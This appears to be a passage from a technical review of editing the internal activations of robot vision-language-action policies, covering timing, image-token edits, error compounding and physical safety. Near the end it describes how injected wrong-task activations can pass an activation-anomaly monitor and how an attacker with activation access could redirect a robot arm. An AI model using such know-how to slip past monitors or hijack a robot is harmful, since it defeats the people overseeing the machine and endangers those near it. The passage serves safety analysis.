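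Two of the supporting experiments are weaker evidence than they appear. When Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. The model may not process negation correctly, since the instruction still names the task. They also restored 70% to 80% success under an empty instruction by injecting π0.5's backbone activations from a normal run, and describe this as a sign that vision dominates. But the backbone had received the correct instruction in that run, so the injected activations could also have carried the instruction.

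Before editing a policy's latents, it is useful to check whether changing the instruction changes its behaviour. On the Object suite, X-VLA still completed the original task 60% to 90% of the time when the instruction named the wrong object. Even an edit that perfectly swapped the object's name inside X-VLA would probably redirect it no more often than the wrong instruction did.

### Edits that suit only one phase

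A robot has to change what it does as it approaches, grasps, carries and releases an object, whereas a text generator can keep the same style throughout. An edit that helps the robot with one step can therefore prevent the next. For example, turning up a pre-grasp latent left π0.5 hovering over its target.

Predicting when an edit will be safe is hard. When Jin and colleagues removed a latent from π0.5's action expert for 30 steps at a time, the more harmful moment varied between tasks. On one task from the Spatial suite, an early removal left no successes in 15 rollouts, while one just before the expected end left 7. On a LIBERO-10 task, the later removal did more harm, leaving 5 successes compared with 12 after the earlier one.

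Grant and colleagues found a more regular pattern in GR00T. Removing SAE latents throughout the rollout lowered success from 100% to 69.5%, and removing them only in the early part lowered it almost as much, to 70.3%. Removing them only in the middle or late part lowered it to about 86%. For π0.5, they report that steering did the most damage while the robot was carrying an object. A schedule tuned on one policy may therefore be wrong for another.

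Zhao and colleagues adjust an edit's strength to the robot's own motion. They do not use an SAE or aim at a particular behaviour. In the last third of the layers, their method replaces each layer's update $u_\ell$ with a running average of the updates so far:

$$m_\ell = \beta_t\, m_{\ell-1} + (1-\beta_t)\, u_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + m_\ell$$

With $\beta_t = 0$, the policy runs unedited. The method sets $\beta_t$ between 0.25 and 0.55 at each step, based on how the hand has just moved. It raises $\beta_t$ when the hand moves steadily in one direction and lowers it when speed or rotation changes suddenly, because sudden changes often occur around a grasp or a fine adjustment.

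On five SimplerEnv tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 30.3% of the time without the edit, 31.6% with the best of four fixed strengths, and 36.0% with the adaptive version. This is some evidence that timing helps, but the gain depends heavily on the settings. Four other ranges for $\beta_t$ gave between 28.9% and 34.1%, and dropping any one of the four motion signals lowered success to between 30.1% and 31.7%. Zhao and colleagues compared these settings on the same tasks they used for the main result. On a real robot, π0.5 put a pear in a bowl in 19 of 40 attempts with the method and 17 of 40 without it, which is no detectable difference.

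Two other adaptive methods use different signals. Babu and colleagues adjust the steering strength using feedback on the hand's height or speed. Miao and colleagues gate some directions more than others, but in the basic version of their method the gate is the same at every step. None of the three methods switches a chosen behaviour on for one phase and off for the next, which an operator would need in order to change only the grasp.

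### Edits that have to follow the image

An edit to image tokens must be applied to the right patches, and those change as the robot works. If a camera image is 16 by 16 patches and spans 80 cm of table, each patch spans 5 cm, so an object that the robot carries 20 cm to the side moves four patches. An edit fixed to the original patches would then be applied to bare table. With a wrist camera, nearly everything in the image shifts whenever the arm moves.

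The visual edit in *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* is also hard to continue past the first action chunk, because it takes its new values from a mirrored version of the scene. The researchers would need a new mirrored image at every step, showing the arm and objects where they would be if the layout were reversed.

Tracking the object might not be enough, because an image token can hold information unrelated to its patch. The same paper describes a feature in π0.5 that follows the position of the robot's hand but is active mainly on otherwise unused image tokens near the robot's base. Editing those tokens to change the background could disturb the policy's estimate of the hand's position.

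### Small errors and what they leave behind

A small edit can make the robot fail without making it do anything new. Grant and colleagues tested this by mixing recorded activations into π0.5's last two expert layers at different strengths $\alpha$, where 0 means no injection and 1 means full replacement. Each row has 35 rollouts across seven task pairs.

| $\alpha$ | Followed task A | Completed task B |
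|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 34 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 35 | 5 |
| 1 | 35 | 4 |

At an injection strength of 0.25, the arm rarely followed A, but it completed B only about half the time. Its actions still pointed mostly in the same direction as in an ordinary run of B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.90 without injection. Such deviations can easily make manipulation fail, and each one changes the next image the policy receives. In OpenVLA, reconstruction errors can compound in this way until the arm stalls.

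Editing two consecutive layers also makes the nominal strength $\alpha$ misleading. Layer 17 receives a stream that already contains a share $\alpha$ of the recording, and the second edit mixes in more. If the layer mostly passes its input along, the final share is roughly $1-(1-\alpha)^2$, which is 44% for $\alpha = 0.25$ and 75% for $\alpha = 0.5$. This may partly explain why the arm switched to A so abruptly.

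An edit's effects persist after it ends because the arm and the objects stay where the edit left them. On the UR10e, once the recorded activations ran out, the policy cycled through fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions. A test that stops when the edit ends would miss this behavior.

### Behaviours the policy never learned

Editing activations at the last layer can produce any command that the final readout can output, even for a movement the policy has never made. But the researcher then has to supply the whole movement, as Grant and colleagues did with their recordings, and the policy contributes nothing.

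Early edits rely on the policy's own skill and are limited by it. In the experiment with the filler instruction, inserting the complete activations for the true instruction gave 137 successes, compared with 139 for the true instruction itself. Grant and colleagues point out that these edits restore goals the policy can already carry out in the same scene. They did not test whether the edits could override a competing instruction.

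Editing activations may be able to combine learned behaviours in new ways. Grant and colleagues cite work by Quanyi Li in which blending the text activations of two tasks made π0 chain parts of them into a task it had not been trained on. If the robot has never made a movement, though, there may be no useful activations to blend.

### Physical safety and the size of an edit

No published method guarantees a safe value of $\alpha$ on a real robot. Jin and colleagues used only mild edits on their hardware and left the question of safe limits to future work.

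The value of $\alpha$ alone doesn't fix the size of the edit. Under the scaling rule, the same $\alpha$ makes an edit ten times as large when the latent is ten times as active. Limiting the size of the edit would still not limit the movement, because later layers can amplify the change and the resulting movement affects the next image. π0.5's action expert responds steeply to $\alpha$, which leaves little margin for error in setting it.

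The range of safe multipliers also differs between policies, so a range that is harmless for one can't be assumed safe for another. When Grant and colleagues multiplied selected latents by −3, π0.5's success rate fell by 84 percentage points and OpenVLA-OFT's by 6. Multiplying by 9 lowered GR00T's by 68 points, and multiplying by 5 lowered SmolVLA's by 3.

Switching off an edit may not end its effect on the arm immediately. On Jin and colleagues' robot, π0.5 sent 30 commands a second and computed a new chunk of commands only after sending 50. The arm could therefore keep carrying out edited commands for up to 1.7 seconds unless the software discarded the rest of the chunk. OpenVLA computes one action at a time, which took about 0.2 seconds in Babu and colleagues' tests, so switching off an edit could take effect much sooner.

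A monitor that stops the robot when its activations look abnormal would accept many activations from the wrong task if it were calibrated on all the robot's tasks. Grant and colleagues measured how far the injected activations were from normal ones, using a distance that accounts for how much each direction usually varies. When they defined "normal" using tasks other than A, only 6.5% of the injected activations at layer 17 fell within the range that covers 95% of normal ones. When they included A, 38.9% did. The distance is also a poor measure of danger, because random vectors were at least as far from normal and made the arm move incoherently instead of carrying out another task.

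Grant and colleagues warn that someone with access to a policy's activations could use injection to redirect a deployed robot arm. That person could usually send the arm false commands directly, so a last-layer injection adds little to the threat. An edit to an early layer is more worrying because it can be a single fixed direction, and the policy would then carry out the wrong task competently.

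Limiting the robot's commands is a more dependable safeguard than limiting $\alpha$. A separate controller can cap the arm's speed and force and keep it out of forbidden areas, whatever happens inside the network. It would stop a wild swing, but not a smooth, gentle movement that picks up the wrong object.
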